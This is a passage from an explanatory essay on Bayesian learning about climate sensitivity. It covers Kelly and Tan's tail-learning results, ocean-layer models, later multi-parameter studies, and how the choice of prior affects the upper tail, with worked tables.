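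Much of the speed of Kelly and Tan's result comes from the shallow ocean in these worlds. Even the less sensitive world warms by 0.43°C in five years with no increase in greenhouse gases, because with a β1 of 0.65 it closes 35% of the remaining gap to equilibrium each year. That rate corresponds to the heat capacity of a layer of water about 35 metres deep. The two planets compared earlier had the equivalent of somewhat over 200 metres, and they were only 0.12°C apart after ten years, although one was twice as sensitive as the other and the forcing was larger.

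### The simulated tail

Kelly and Tan ran the full model, in which weather is random and the planner chooses emissions, 150 times for each true value of ECS. When the true value was 2.76°C, the averages were as follows.

| Year | Probability of ECS above 4.26°C | 95% interval for ECS |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16.5% | 0.97 to 7.09°C |
| 2010 | 1.3% | 2.07 to 3.57°C |
| 2015 | 0.02% | 2.39 to 3.30°C |
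| 2020 | below 0.0001% | 2.51 to 3.19°C |
| 2050 | below 0.0001% | 2.71 to 3.00°C |

(The first interval omits only the top 5% of the prior. Its lower end, 0.97°C, is the ECS that results if β1 is zero.)

The 1.3% for 2010 is higher than the 0.4% calculated by hand, at least partly because some simulated planners meet a few warm years early on and take longer to rule out the high values. The time needed also varied with luck in the three runs that Kelly and Tan show individually. The planners in these runs excluded the tail with 99.9% confidence after 7, 10 and 5 years, and the slowest run began with several warm shocks.

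The planner can reject an ECS of 6°C without ever seeing a catastrophe, because ordinary years would already look different if ECS were that high. Kelly and Tan call their result surprising because economists had commonly assumed that learning about the tail must be slow. Weitzman had argued in 2009 that data about disasters accumulate slowly because disasters are rare. That is a good argument about hurricanes or stock market crashes, where the tail describes how often extreme events occur, but the tail of ECS reflects ignorance about a single fixed number. Kelly and Tan suggest that fat tails in other fields might shrink in the same way, provided that they too come from an unknown parameter.

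Kelly and Tan give three reasons for the speed. The tail holds only about a sixth of the prior probability, so it does not take many readings to reduce it to 1% or 0.1%. The weather shocks are small compared with the warming that a high ECS would produce. And most of the prior lies at moderate values, for which learning is fast, which keeps the average learning time short. This last reason applies only to the average, and would not speed up learning if the true ECS were very high.

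### The two tests

Kelly and Tan defined the tail as all ECS values more than 1.5°C above the planner's current mean estimate. Tail learning is complete in the first year when the planner can reject the whole tail at 99% or 99.9% confidence and never later has to reverse that rejection. Full learning is complete when the planner can reject, with 95% confidence, all values more than 5% away from the true one. If the true ECS is 2.76°C, those are the values below 2.62°C and above 2.90°C.

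Kelly and Tan computed the average time for each of 50 possible true values, then averaged those times, weighting each by the prior probability of its true value. This gives the time that someone in 2005 should have expected without knowing the true value.

| Version of the model and test | Tail learning, 99% | Tail learning, 99.9% | Full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.0 years | 14.6 years | 85.4 years |
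| With an ocean layer | 15.8 years | 24.4 years | 110.5 years |
| Basic model, counting the first rejection even if later reversed | 6.9 years | 10.4 years | 71.1 years |
| With an ocean layer, counting the first rejection | 11.2 years | 17.4 years | 94.9 years |

The ocean layer is a second body of water that exchanges heat with the surface and delays the approach to equilibrium. It lengthens tail learning by more than two thirds, though Kelly and Tan describe the learning times as only slightly longer. They argue that the planner mainly has to separate an upward trend from the weather, and that the ocean's temperature hardly changes from one year to the next. Tail learning still takes less than 25 years at the stricter confidence level, so the qualitative result holds with this particular ocean model.

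The times for full learning agree with earlier research. In 1999 Kelly and Charles Kolstad found that learning the heat capacity of the ocean would take about 90 years, and in 2007 Andrew Leach found that learning about climate sensitivity was extremely slow. Kelly, Heutel and colleagues still summarize the literature as finding that learning is relatively slow. Kelly and Tan don't dispute those results, but use the same kind of model to ask how soon observation can rule out the fat upper tail.

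### When the true value is high

Learning times depend heavily on the true ECS:

| True ECS | Border of the tail | Tail learning, 99.9% | Full learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 3.5°C | 5.1 years | 57 years |
| 2.76°C | 4.26°C | 7.2 years | 63.8 years |
| 5°C | 6.5°C | 16.1 years | 105.6 years |

Tail learning takes almost 50 years at a border of 10°C, which corresponds to a true ECS of 8.5°C. It takes 90 years or more for the highest values that Kelly and Tan plot.

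The border is always 1.5°C above the true value in this table, but the gap in β1, which the planner estimates, shrinks as the true value rises. β1 rises by 0.21 between 2 and 3.5°C, by 0.12 between 2.76 and 4.26°C, and by only 0.045 between 5 and 6.5°C. The evidence needed is inversely proportional to the square of this gap, so the planner on the 5°C planet needs between seven and eight times as much as the planner on the 2.76°C planet. But the 5°C planet warms more, so each year supplies more evidence and the time needed only doubles.

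The border column also shows that tail learning does not mean the same thing in every row. On the 5°C planet, the planner learns that ECS is not above 6.5°C. But 5°C was itself in the tail in 2005, when the border stood at 4.26°C. As the evidence raises the planner's mean estimate, the border rises with it, and the test ends by excluding values far above the truth while the planner accepts that one of the original bad cases is real. (The working paper's text measures the border from the planner's current estimate, while its captions measure it from the true value. The two agree once the estimate has settled.)

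So the expected time of 14.6 years is the average time the planner takes to rule out an ECS more than 1.5°C above the best estimate, wherever that estimate ends up. It is not the time needed to rule out an ECS above 4.26°C. Under the planner's prior, there is a 16.5% chance that ECS really is above 4.26°C, and in that case the evidence will eventually confirm it. The average counts those cases as successes once the planner has ruled out much higher values.

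Kelly and Tan had a reason for letting the border move. If it stayed fixed at, say, 5°C, a planner on a planet with an ECS of 4.9°C would have to distinguish two nearly identical values, and the learning time could be arbitrarily long. Their equation shows how serious this is. With constant concentrations and no weather shocks, excluding everything above 4.26°C with 99.9% confidence takes 7 years if the true value is 2.76°C. It takes about 23 years if the true value is 3.5°C, and about 170 years if it is 4.0°C. (Rising concentrations would shorten the longer times, since evidence accumulates faster on a warmer planet.)

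Whether and how soon the planner can rule out the original tail, meaning values above 4.26°C, therefore depends on the true ECS. If ECS is close to the planner's first estimate or below it, the planner can rule out the tail within about a decade. If ECS is between 3.5 and 4.26°C, this takes decades or longer. If ECS is above 4.26°C, correct evidence will never rule out the tail.

### How much of the gap comes from the tests

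The planner has learned a great deal about the central value by the time the tail is gone, even though tail learning takes 9 to 15 years and full learning takes 85. In the simulated runs with a true value of 2.76°C, the planner's 95% interval is only 0.9°C wide by 2015, less than a third of the width of Charney's range.

Full learning is slow mainly because Kelly and Tan's test for it is so strict. If the true ECS is 2.76°C, the planner must reject values at least 1.5°C too high to pass the tail test, but values only 0.14°C away to pass the full test. In terms of β1, the distance on the upper side is 0.123 for the tail test and 0.017 for the full test. The smaller distance alone would require about 55 times as much evidence. But the full test requires only 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% for the tail test, so it takes about 15 times as much evidence overall. Full learning would have been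 complete much sooner if it had meant getting within 0.5°C of the truth.

Any learner rejects distant values before close ones, but doing so could take ten years or two hundred. Kelly and Tan's contribution is the estimate that a decade or two of readings can rule out the tail if the true ECS is moderate, because the tail is then far enough from the true value relative to the noise. That estimate depends on their equation and its parameters.

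### A fat tail with almost nothing in it

Kelly and Tan point out that the tail remains fat no matter how many readings the planner collects. The readings reduce the tail's mass, but its far end still declines at the same rate.

β1 cannot exceed 1 in the formula, however high ECS is. An ECS of 10,000°C corresponds to a β1 of 0.9999, and 20,000°C to 0.99995. These two values imply practically the same temperatures for the coming years, so readings cannot distinguish between them, and Bayes' rule reduces both probabilities by the same factor. In the prior, the density far out in the tail falls as the inverse square of ECS, so the density at 20,000°C is about a quarter of the density at 10,000°C. After ten years of readings, it is still about a quarter. The same holds for any pair of sufficiently high values, so the tail still declines as a power of ECS.

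The common factor, however, is enormous. If ten years of temperatures follow the 2.76°C path at constant concentrations, the likelihood ratio between 2.76°C and any of these extremely high values is about 10²⁶, so the planner divides the whole far end of the tail by that number without changing its shape. Nearer the middle, values between 4 and 10°C differ noticeably in β1, so the readings lower the probability of 10°C far more than that of 4°C, and the curve there becomes much steeper. Kelly and Tan describe the upper tail after a small number of observations as close to exponential. It is still formally fat, but only at temperatures with no physical meaning.

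In their simulations, Kelly and Tan cut the distribution off at an ECS of 26.8°C, partly for computational reasons and partly because infinite temperatures are impossible. This cutoff is why the initial tail mass is 16.5% rather than the roughly 17% given by the uncut formula.

Weitzman's dismal theorem depends on the shape of the uncut tail, and Kelly and Tan say clearly that they have not refuted it. Without an upper limit, the theorem would hold after fifty years of readings as it did in 2005. With a limit, the amount the planner should pay to avoid the worst cases depends on their total probability, which falls quickly.

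In their 2021 survey, Conte and Kelly state the result more cautiously than the working paper did. They write that learning flattens the tail considerably "in the first few decades", whereas the working paper's introduction gave less than a decade for a moderate ECS and 99% confidence. They also link fast learning to feedbacks that raise the temperature quickly. Feedbacks that take longer to appear affect each year's temperature less, so the planner learns about them more slowly.

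## Does the result survive a slow ocean and more unknowns?

Kelly and Tan's planner had to learn only the strength of the feedbacks. Even in the version with an ocean layer, the planner knew exactly how that layer behaved. Other researchers, whose hypothetical observers have more to learn, estimate learning times ranging from a few decades to thousands of years. Much of the difference comes from what they assume the observer already knows.

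### A second unknown

Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, also had only one unknown, the heat capacity of the ocean, and learning was still slow. Leach (2007), in *The climate change learning curve*, had two, which in Kelly and Tan's equation are β1, the carry-over of warming from year to year, and β2, the yearly warming from doubled carbon dioxide. The 2004 working paper, *The Climate Change Learning Curve*, reports that learning may take thousands of years with both unknown, and presents this as a correction to earlier predictions that it would be quick.

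The second unknown matters so much because ECS is β2/(1 − β1), so the observer needs both numbers. A steady rise in greenhouse gases makes them hard to separate. Suppose the greenhouse term in the equation grows by 2% a year. A planet with an ECS of 2.76°C that closes 35% of the gap to equilibrium each year can follow exactly the same warming path as a planet with an ECS of 5.2°C that closes only 2%. The paths can match because the more sensitive planet still has much of its warming to come, while the other is already close to equilibrium.

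The observer can tell these two planets apart only by how they respond to weather. After an unusually hot year, the first loses 35% of the extra warmth by the following year and the second loses 2%. The observer learns slowly from this difference. Kelly and Tan's planner learned faster as the planet warmed, but here learning doesn't speed up, because weather shocks stay the same size.

Leach's result is about learning the parameters rather than rejecting the highest values of ECS, but it shows how much Kelly and Tan gained by treating β2 as known.

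Later models included more unknowns. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier, 2025) reports that Ring and Schlesinger's 2012 study jointly estimated the climate feedback, the rate at which heat diffuses into the ocean and the strength of aerosol cooling. The paper also reports that most studies of this kind find that learning about ECS is possible by the end of the century.

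### Fast and slow warming

The ocean causes trouble because it responds at two speeds. Bauer and colleagues use a model with two layers of water, a shallow one that warms along with the air and a much larger one beneath it:

C1 dT1/dt = F − λT1 + εγ(T2 − T1)

C2 dT2/dt = γ(T1 − T2)

T1 and T2 are the temperatures of the upper and lower layers, and C1 and C2 are their heat capacities. F is the forcing and λ the feedback parameter, as before. The new parameter γ measures how readily heat passes between the layers. (ε, the efficacy, adjusts how strongly the deep ocean's heat uptake holds back surface warming. Setting it to 1 keeps the algebra simple.)

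The upper layer adjusts in about 10 years and the deep ocean in about 200. After 50 years of constant forcing, the fast part of the warming is therefore 99% complete and the slow part only about 22%. In the early decades the deep ocean has hardly warmed, so it draws heat from the surface and acts like a second feedback of strength γ. For doubled carbon dioxide, the fast warming is approximately F/(λ + γ), which is also roughly the TCR. The final warming is F/λ. Subtracting one from the other gives the slow part, and dividing the slow part by the fast part gives a simple ratio:

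slow warming / fast warming = γ/λ

A high ECS means a small λ, so more of the warming comes late. The figures below use the central values from Bauer and colleagues, which are a γ of 0.7 and a forcing of about 3.77 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2.

| ECS | λ | Fast warming | Slow warming | Slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.89 | 1.5°C | 0.5°C | 0.4 |
| 3°C | 1.26 | 1.9°C | 1.1°C | 0.6 |
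| 4.5°C | 0.84 | 2.5°C | 2.0°C | 0.8 |
| 6°C | 0.63 | 2.8°C | 3.2°C | 1.1 |
| 10°C | 0.38 | 3.5°C | 6.5°C | 1.9 |

Doubling ECS from 3 to 6°C raises the fast warming by less than half. The fast warming can't exceed F/γ, or 5.4°C, however high ECS is. With these values and ε still at 1, the slow response takes about 220 years when ECS is 3°C and 300 years when it is 6°C.

Suppose an observer has measured the fast warming perfectly but knows γ only to within 30%. The measurement fixes the sum λ + γ, so any error in γ becomes an equal and opposite error in λ. The observer's estimate of ECS would then lie between 2.6 and 3.6°C if the true value is 3°C, and between 4.5 and 9°C if it is 6°C.

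Baker and Roe explored these timescales in 2009, in a paper subtitled *Why Is Climate Change So Predictable?* In 2007 they had asked why climate sensitivity was so unpredictable. The two titles are compatible because the fast response produces most of this century's warming, and observations constrain it well. The poorly constrained part of ECS is warming that mostly arrives later.

### When two values can be told apart

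Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014), in *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*, estimated when this learning would occur. They ran perfect-model experiments, in which a model of known sensitivity produces artificial observations of global temperature and ocean heat uptake, and an observer uses the same model to try to recover that sensitivity. The last column below gives their results, and the middle column gives the difference between the two values of λ, using the same forcing as before.

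| Values of ECS | Difference in λ | Statistically distinguishable by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3°C | 1.26 | 2030 |
| 3 and 4.5°C | 0.42 | 2040 |
| 4.5 and 6°C | 0.21 | 2065 |

Each pair is 1.5°C apart, but the difference in λ shrinks by a factor of three from the first pair to the second and by a factor of two from the second to the third. If the evidence needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, as it did for Kelly and Tan's planner, the last pair needs 36 times as much as the first. The dates differ by much less than a factor of 36 because the signal keeps growing as carbon dioxide accumulates. Urban and colleagues still found learning slowest at the high sensitivities that cause the most concern, which they attributed to the ocean's longer response time.

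They considered their dates optimistic in assuming heat measurements for the whole ocean, and pessimistic in relying on a simple model that uses only global totals. A perfect-model experiment is also optimistic by design, because the observer's model has the right structure, which nobody studying the real climate can count on.

The dates for the moderate values are later than Kelly and Tan's results suggest, but they still fall within decades. An observer on a planet with an ECS of 3°C could reject 4.5°C by 2040, and presumably 6°C sooner, since it is further from 3°C.

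In *What is the effect of unresolved internal climate variability on climate sensitivity estimates?*, Olson, Sriver and colleagues (2012) asked how much an observer could have learned from the existing record. They used a more detailed climate model and treated as unknown ECS, the mixing of heat into the ocean and the strength of aerosol cooling. For each assumed true ECS, they generated 60 artificial histories with different random variations, covering surface temperature from 1850 to 2006 and heat in the top 700 metres of the ocean from 1950 to 2003.

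With a true ECS of 3.1°C, the observer's 68% interval was on average 3.5°C wide, and the best estimate missed the truth by an average of 1.1°C. With a true ECS of 4.8°C, the interval was 4.5°C wide and the average miss was 2.0°C. In both cases, the observer started by treating all values from 1.1 to 11.2°C as equally likely. A more informative prior narrowed the interval for a true ECS of 3.1°C to 1.5°C, so much of the width came from the starting assumptions.

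Natural variability alone accounted for most of the rest. When Olson and colleagues removed the other sources of error, the 68% interval for a true value of 3.1°C narrowed only from 3.5°C wide to 3.0°C, and one of the 60 histories produced a best estimate of 7.5°C. The real Earth has only one such history, so all estimates based on the warming record share the same chance error from natural variability.

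Better instruments can't remove that variability. *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, by Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, models a planner who can pay for more thermometers. The model has two ocean layers but only one unknown, the feedback factor f. The planner bought far more observations than the world pays for now, and so learned faster. The benefit is limited, though, because measurement error accounts for only part of the noise. In the paper, the total year-to-year noise in observed temperature is 0.10°C, with 0.06°C from measurement error and 0.08°C from natural variation. (The variances add, not the standard deviations.) Perfect thermometers would reduce the variance by 36%, so at a given level of warming the planner would need about a third fewer readings.

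### A dozen unknowns

The September 2025 preprint by Bauer and colleagues assumes an observer who knows the least. Bauer and colleagues argue that earlier studies treated only a few parameters as uncertain and took the forcing from carbon dioxide as known. Their observer is unsure of this forcing, the strength of aerosol cooling, the feedback parameter, the heat capacity of each layer, the heat exchange between layers, the efficacy and the starting temperatures. Most of the physical parameters start with an uncertainty of 30%.

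The two-layer model generates artificial observations of surface temperature and ocean heat content from 2020 onwards, under a mid-range emissions scenario in which aerosol pollution declines. Each of 500 ensemble members starts from a different set of parameter values drawn from the prior. An algorithm adjusts these values to fit the observations, with a penalty for moving them far from where they started. The spread of the 500 fitted sets approximates the posterior.

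If the true ECS is 3°C, observations up to 2050 bring the median estimate to 2.86°C and shrink the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles by 42%. The range for TCR shrinks by 65%, and the range for warming in 2100 falls from 1.6 to about 0.5°C. So this observer learns more about the coming decades than about the eventual equilibrium.

ECS is much harder to constrain if its true value is high. For a true value of about 5°C, the range is still 2.9°C wide in 2100, and the central estimate is off by 16%. At the low end of the values tested, the range narrows to 1.16°C by then. The range for TCR depends much less on the true value. With data to 2050, it is 33% to 44% as wide as the prior's. The range for ECS is 40% to 109% as wide as the prior's, so in the worst case thirty years of observations leave ECS less certain than at the start.

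Ocean heat content is a useful second observation because it shows how much of the forcing the planet has not yet radiated away. But it constrains only the difference F − λT, and a strong forcing with a strong feedback parameter can give the same difference as a weaker pair. If the planet has warmed by 1.5°C, a forcing of 3.0 watts per square metre with a λ of 0.6 leaves 2.1 watts per square metre for the ocean, and so does a forcing of 3.3 with a λ of 0.8. The first pair implies an ECS of 6.3°C and the second 5.2°C. If λ is about 2, however, the ocean takes up very little heat and the planet is almost in equilibrium, so a 10% error in the forcing hardly changes the estimate of ECS. Bauer and colleagues found this ambiguity in their high-sensitivity runs, where the fitted forcing and feedback parameter both came out too strong.

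They report ranges and central estimates but not the probability above any threshold, so comparing their results with Kelly and Tan's requires a rough conversion. Their priors imply about a 14% probability that ECS exceeds 4.5°C and about a 5% probability that it exceeds 6°C. If the posterior for the 3°C planet has the shape of Roe and Baker's distribution, a median of 2.86°C and a range 42% narrower imply probabilities of about 5% above 4.5°C and about 1% above 6°C in 2050.

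On this estimate, the observer on a moderate planet can reject 6°C with roughly 99% confidence after thirty years, and 4.5°C with only about 95%. This roughly agrees with Urban and colleagues, but it is far slower than in Kelly and Tan's simulations, where the observer on a moderate planet needed years rather than decades.

The exact figures could be off in either direction. The simulated planet starts 2020 with only 0.46°C of surface warming, about a third of the 1.29°C that Forster and colleagues gave for 2019, and less warming provides less evidence about λ. But the model also holds λ constant, and Bauer and colleagues expect learning to be slower if λ varies with the pattern of warming.

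### Learning that widens the range

Bayes' rule allows an observation to widen the range, here to 109% of the prior's. Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, use "disconcerting learning" to mean new knowledge that makes a distribution wider. They distinguish it from negative learning, Oppenheimer and colleagues' 2008 term for beliefs that move away from the truth. The two can occur separately, so an observer may become less certain while getting closer to the truth. In the conclusions, which Curry (2013) reprinted in the blog post *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, Hannart and colleagues attribute disconcerting learning to surprising but inconclusive evidence. Skewed or heavy-tailed distributions, such as that of ECS, are especially prone to it.

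In 2005, for example, Kelly and Tan's planner has a 5–95% range for ECS of 1.7 to 7.1°C. Suppose the next year is 0.22°C warmer than expected, twice the standard deviation of the weather. The planner's estimate of β1 becomes more precise, with its standard deviation falling by a quarter, but its mean rises to 0.78, where small differences in β1 mean large differences in ECS. The range for ECS therefore widens to 2.5–16°C, and the probability that ECS is above 4.26°C rises from 17% to 52%.

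If the next year matches an ECS of 2.76°C, the range shrinks to between 2.4 and 5.6°C and the tail probability drops to about 20%. Under the planner's prior, roughly a quarter of possible first readings would widen the range. So although the average tail mass falls smoothly in Kelly and Tan's simulations, some individual paths are uneven.

Hannart and colleagues expect the uncertainty to shrink eventually, as further evidence confirms initially surprising findings. They infer that the width of the ECS range is a poor measure of progress in climate science. That seems right over short periods, but it doesn't excuse a range that never narrows.

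Two preliminary studies looked for such detours in the actual record. *Learning about the climate sensitivity* (Tanaka and O'Neill, 2010) used a simple climate model with the observations available at successive dates between 1930 and 2000. The best estimate of ECS rose in some periods and fell in others, so it must at times have moved in the wrong direction, whatever the true value is. The estimate's path also depended strongly on how the study treated uncertainty about the forcing.

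Johansson, Häggström and O'Neill (2013), in *Learning about climate sensitivity over time*, compared estimates of ECS using data up to 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. ECS remained poorly constrained until 2000, and the last decade of data narrowed the estimate. They weren't sure the narrowing was real, because their model may have understated natural variability. A model that understates it will give too much weight to ten unusual years, and may rule out a high ECS that is true.

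### Rejecting and confirming high values

In all the models that vary the true ECS, high values are the hardest to establish, but a false high value can be rejected fairly soon. If ECS is really 3°C, rejecting 6°C requires distinguishing a λ of 1.26 from one of 0.63. If ECS is really 6°C, rejecting 3°C involves the same difference. But establishing that ECS is close to 6°C also requires rejecting 4.5 and 9°C, each of which differs from it by only 0.21 in λ. Because that difference is a third as large, detecting it takes about nine times as much evidence at a given level of warming and noise.

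The prior makes confirmation slower still. Kelly and Tan's planner starts with odds of about 5 to 1 against the tail. Rejecting the tail with 99% confidence therefore takes a likelihood ratio of only 20 against it, while confirming it with the same confidence takes a ratio of 500 in its favour. Because the ratios from independent readings multiply, confirming the tail takes about twice as many readings of equal strength as rejecting it.

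According to the dates in Urban and colleagues, an observer on a planet with a sensitivity of 3°C can rule out 4.5°C or more by about 2040, but an observer on a 6°C planet can't rule out 4.5°C until 2065. Ruling out 9°C on the 6°C planet would probably take longer, because λ differs as much between 6°C and 9°C as between 4.5°C and 6°C, and slow warming makes up an even larger share of the total. In the meantime, the observer on the 6°C planet would see fast warming that was above average but not extraordinary. If the forcing and the deep ocean are unknown, a planet of more moderate sensitivity could also produce that record.

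Failure to exclude the tail is therefore weak evidence that ECS is high. If observers on planets with moderate ECS usually reject 6°C by some date, and observers on planets with high ECS usually don't, then an observer who still can't reject it by that date has some reason to suspect that ECS is high. The evidence is weaker the more often bad luck or poor knowledge of the forcing would delay rejection on a planet with moderate ECS.

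Moderate values of ECS dominate Kelly and Tan's average learning time, so the average does not show this difference between planets. Imagine six equally likely planets, five of which need 8 years to reject their tails while the sixth, a highly sensitive one, needs 50. The average is 15 years, but the sensitive planet takes more than three times as long. The average is a fair forecast of the wait, but it is less useful for judging the harm from waiting, because delay does the most harm on the slow planet. If delay does ten times as much harm there, weighting each planet by that harm raises the average to 36 years.

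## How much of the tail comes from the choice of prior?

How long it takes to reject the tail depends partly on how much probability it had at the start. In *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, Annan and Hargreaves (2006) argued that a common choice of prior had produced much of the published tail. Several studies at the time put the probability of an ECS above 6°C at more than 5%. In their view, the evidence had never supported such figures, so better inference could remove most of the tail immediately rather than after decades of new observations. They published a later version of the argument in 2011 as *On the generation and interpretation of probabilistic estimates of climate sensitivity*.

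### What a uniform prior assumes

A uniform prior treats all values between two limits as equally likely. Researchers often chose one for ECS because it seemed to express ignorance and kept them from counting the same data twice. But a uniform prior from 0 to 20°C amounts to a belief that ECS has a 70% chance of exceeding 6°C and a 50% chance of exceeding 10°C. Lowering the upper limit to 10°C still leaves a 40% chance that ECS exceeds 6°C, and makes ECS more than twice as likely to lie outside Charney's range as inside it. Annan and Hargreaves pointed out that scientists had never held such a view. Svante Arrhenius estimated about 5°C in 1896, and the later model-based estimates were all clearly lower.

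A prior like this is hard to correct with data. The data constrain λ, and very high values of ECS all correspond to a λ close to zero. Unless the data completely exclude a λ of zero, the likelihood levels off as ECS rises instead of falling to zero. If the prior had no upper limit, the area under the posterior would be infinite, so researchers have to choose a limit, and their choice affects the answer. Annan and Hargreaves used the same satellite data with upper limits of 10, 20 and 50°C and obtained very different probabilities of an ECS above 6°C.

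A prior that is uniform in one quantity is not uniform in others. Suppose someone measures X as 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A uniform prior on X gives a 2.3% chance that X is above 3. A uniform prior on X⁴ gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ is above 81, which is the same event. Someone who accepts both figures should be willing to pay 0.97 for a bet that returns 1 if X is below 3, and 0.07 for a bet that returns 1 if X⁴ is above 81. Together the bets cost 1.04 and return 1, so this person loses 0.04 whatever X turns out to be.

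### The same evidence with different priors

For ECS, the obvious alternative is a prior that is uniform in λ. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, estimated λ from what researchers know about clouds, water vapour and the other feedbacks. They arrived at 1.30 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With a forcing of 4 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide, this corresponds to an ECS of 3.1°C. The likelihood of an ECS of 10°C is then 12% of the maximum, and it never drops below 1.3%, however high ECS is. (The assessment measures sensitivity over the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In models this is on average slightly lower than ECS, a difference that the example ignores.)

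The table combines this likelihood with each of five priors. Annan and Hargreaves devised the long-tailed prior as a test. Its density is proportional to 1/[(ECS − 2.5)² + 3] between 0 and 20°C. They suspected that it would have caused alarm if Charney's panel had published it.

| Prior | Above 4.5°C before the evidence | Above 4.5°C after | Above 6°C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in ECS, 0 to 10°C | 55% | 43% | 23% |
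| Uniform in ECS, 0 to 20°C | 78% | 52% | 35% |
| Uniform in ECS, 0 to 50°C | 91% | 60% | 46% |
| Long-tailed, 0 to 20°C | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| Uniform in λ, 0.2 to 4 (ECS of 1 to 20°C) | 18% | 17% | 7% |

The two kinds of uniform prior differ so much because λ falls by the same amount when ECS rises from 2 to 2.5°C as when it rises from 5 to 10°C. A prior uniform in λ gives these two ranges the same probability, while a prior uniform in ECS makes the second range ten times as probable as the first.

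With the same upper limit of 20°C, changing from a prior uniform in ECS to one uniform in λ removes two thirds of the probability above 4.5°C, leaving 17%. Roe and Baker's formula gives about the same result, because it is equivalent to a uniform prior on feedbacks and a λ of 1.30 ± 0.44 corresponds to an f of 0.61 with a σf of 0.13. Removing this remaining part of the tail takes more evidence rather than a better prior.

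### One data set at a time

Annan and Hargreaves thought that plenty of evidence already existed, but that researchers were not combining it. A typical study used one data set, such as twentieth-century warming or the cooling after a volcanic eruption, and started again from a uniform prior. Researchers could correctly report that each data set gave no good upper bound by itself, but none of their results represented what a scientist who knew about all the data should believe.

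In the example above, suppose a second, independent line of evidence gives the same λ with the same uncertainty. The probability above 4.5°C falls from 52% to 26% with the prior uniform in ECS up to 20°C, and from 17% to 9% with the prior uniform in λ. After four such lines, the probabilities are 8% and 3%. The choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates, but with the uniform ECS prior it takes between two and three lines of evidence to reach the 17% that the uniform λ prior gives after one.

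For their own estimate, Annan and Hargreaves used Forster and Gregory's analysis of how satellite measurements of the planet's radiation varied with surface temperature. They combined it with a prior based on a 1995 survey of experts, which predated the analysis, and obtained a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.6°C. Using the long-tailed prior instead widened the range only to 1.3 to 4.2°C. They also checked that this prior could yield a high answer. If the satellite data had pointed to a λ of 0.4 ± 0.1, the range would have been 6.4 to 14.3°C. Adding the satellite analysis to two earlier studies that had each combined several data sets gave a 95% limit of no more than 4°C. They concluded that the limit was close to 4°C and certainly well below 6°C.

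The first figure now looks too low. Fourteen years later, both of them co-wrote the assessment by Sherwood and colleagues, which put the 95% limit at 4.7°C. Their satellite evidence also relied on year-to-year variations. Sherwood and Forest report that researchers have broadly judged such variations less convincing as a guide to ECS, because the signals are small and the response differs from the response to greenhouse gases. The claim that the limit is well below 6°C has held up better.

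### Whether the evidence is independent

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if their errors are independent. Henriksson, Arjas and colleagues criticized an earlier calculation by Annan and Hargreaves for assuming that independence (*Comment on "Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity"*, 2010). They also objected that the calculation used probability densities and likelihoods interchangeably, although a density already includes a prior.

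Sherwood and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the problem. Unlike a reading from a different type of instrument, a second reading from the same thermometer repeats the same error and adds no new evidence. If the second line of evidence in the example shared all of its error with the first, the correct probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C would still be 17%, but an observer who assumed the two were independent would report 9%.

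Sherwood and colleagues looked for errors shared among their three lines of evidence (feedback processes, the warming record and past climates). The most serious one they found was the pattern effect. If climate models wrongly predict where the ocean will warm, estimates from both the warming record and feedback processes could be wrong in the same direction. Allowing for this widened the 90% range based on those two lines of evidence from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C. The change is small because the errors specific to each line are much larger than the shared one. This test covers only an error that someone has thought of, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out unexpected ones.

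### Two meanings of probability

The prior still matters when all three lines of evidence are combined. Sherwood and colleagues used a prior uniform in the individual feedbacks, and therefore in λ, for their main result. They also tried an alternative prior uniform in sensitivity up to 20°C. Sherwood and Forest report that switching between the two, both of which had advocates, moved the upper or lower limit of the range as much as leaving out a line of evidence.

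An estimate of ECS can depend on a prior even when the calculation doesn't mention one. Many researchers have computed ECS directly from uncertain measurements of warming and forcing, without stating a prior. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) re-examined such estimates, including their own from 2006, and showed that many amount to Bayesian calculations with an unstated prior.

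Sherwood and Forest trace part of the disagreement to what people mean by probability. They want it to express what someone expects and would bet a lot of money on, because decisions require that. On this view, a prior is wrong if nobody believes it. The independent researcher Nicholas Lewis wants probability ranges to be calibrated, so that over many uses a 90% range contains the true value about 90% of the time. He argues in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025) that a prior based on expectations doesn't guarantee this, and may count evidence twice if those expectations came from the same data. He uses a Jeffreys prior, which is calculated from how informative the data are expected to be at each possible value of ECS.

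Both views count against the uniform ECS prior. Hardly anyone believes that ECS is more likely than not to exceed 10°C, and Lewis finds that the uniform prior greatly overstates the chance of very high values. For evidence about feedback processes and the warming record, his own prior is nearly uniform in λ.

### Lewis's lower range

In 2022 Lewis reworked the 2020 assessment with his own prior and many revised inputs. This lowered the median from 3.1°C to 2.16°C and the 90% range from 2.3–4.7°C to 1.55–3.2°C. Sherwood and Forest attributed the result to selective use of evidence, mainly his rejection of a large pattern effect and his assumption of weaker past aerosol cooling. They thought these two choices had let Lewis use the warming record to rule out a high ECS. In May 2025, commenting on the preprint of Lewis's reply, Sherwood added that the narrowing came mainly from a prior few scientists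 accept, and asked for a breakdown of the causes.

Lewis supplied one in the published version. Each row of the table adds a change to those above it.

| Change | Median | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 assessment | 3.1°C | 4.7°C |
| Lewis's prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23°C | 5.05°C |
| Carbon dioxide forcing, and the ratio of ECS to the 150-year measure | 2.82°C | 4.35°C |
| IPCC figures for past warming and for forcing other than aerosols | 2.64°C | 4.1°C |
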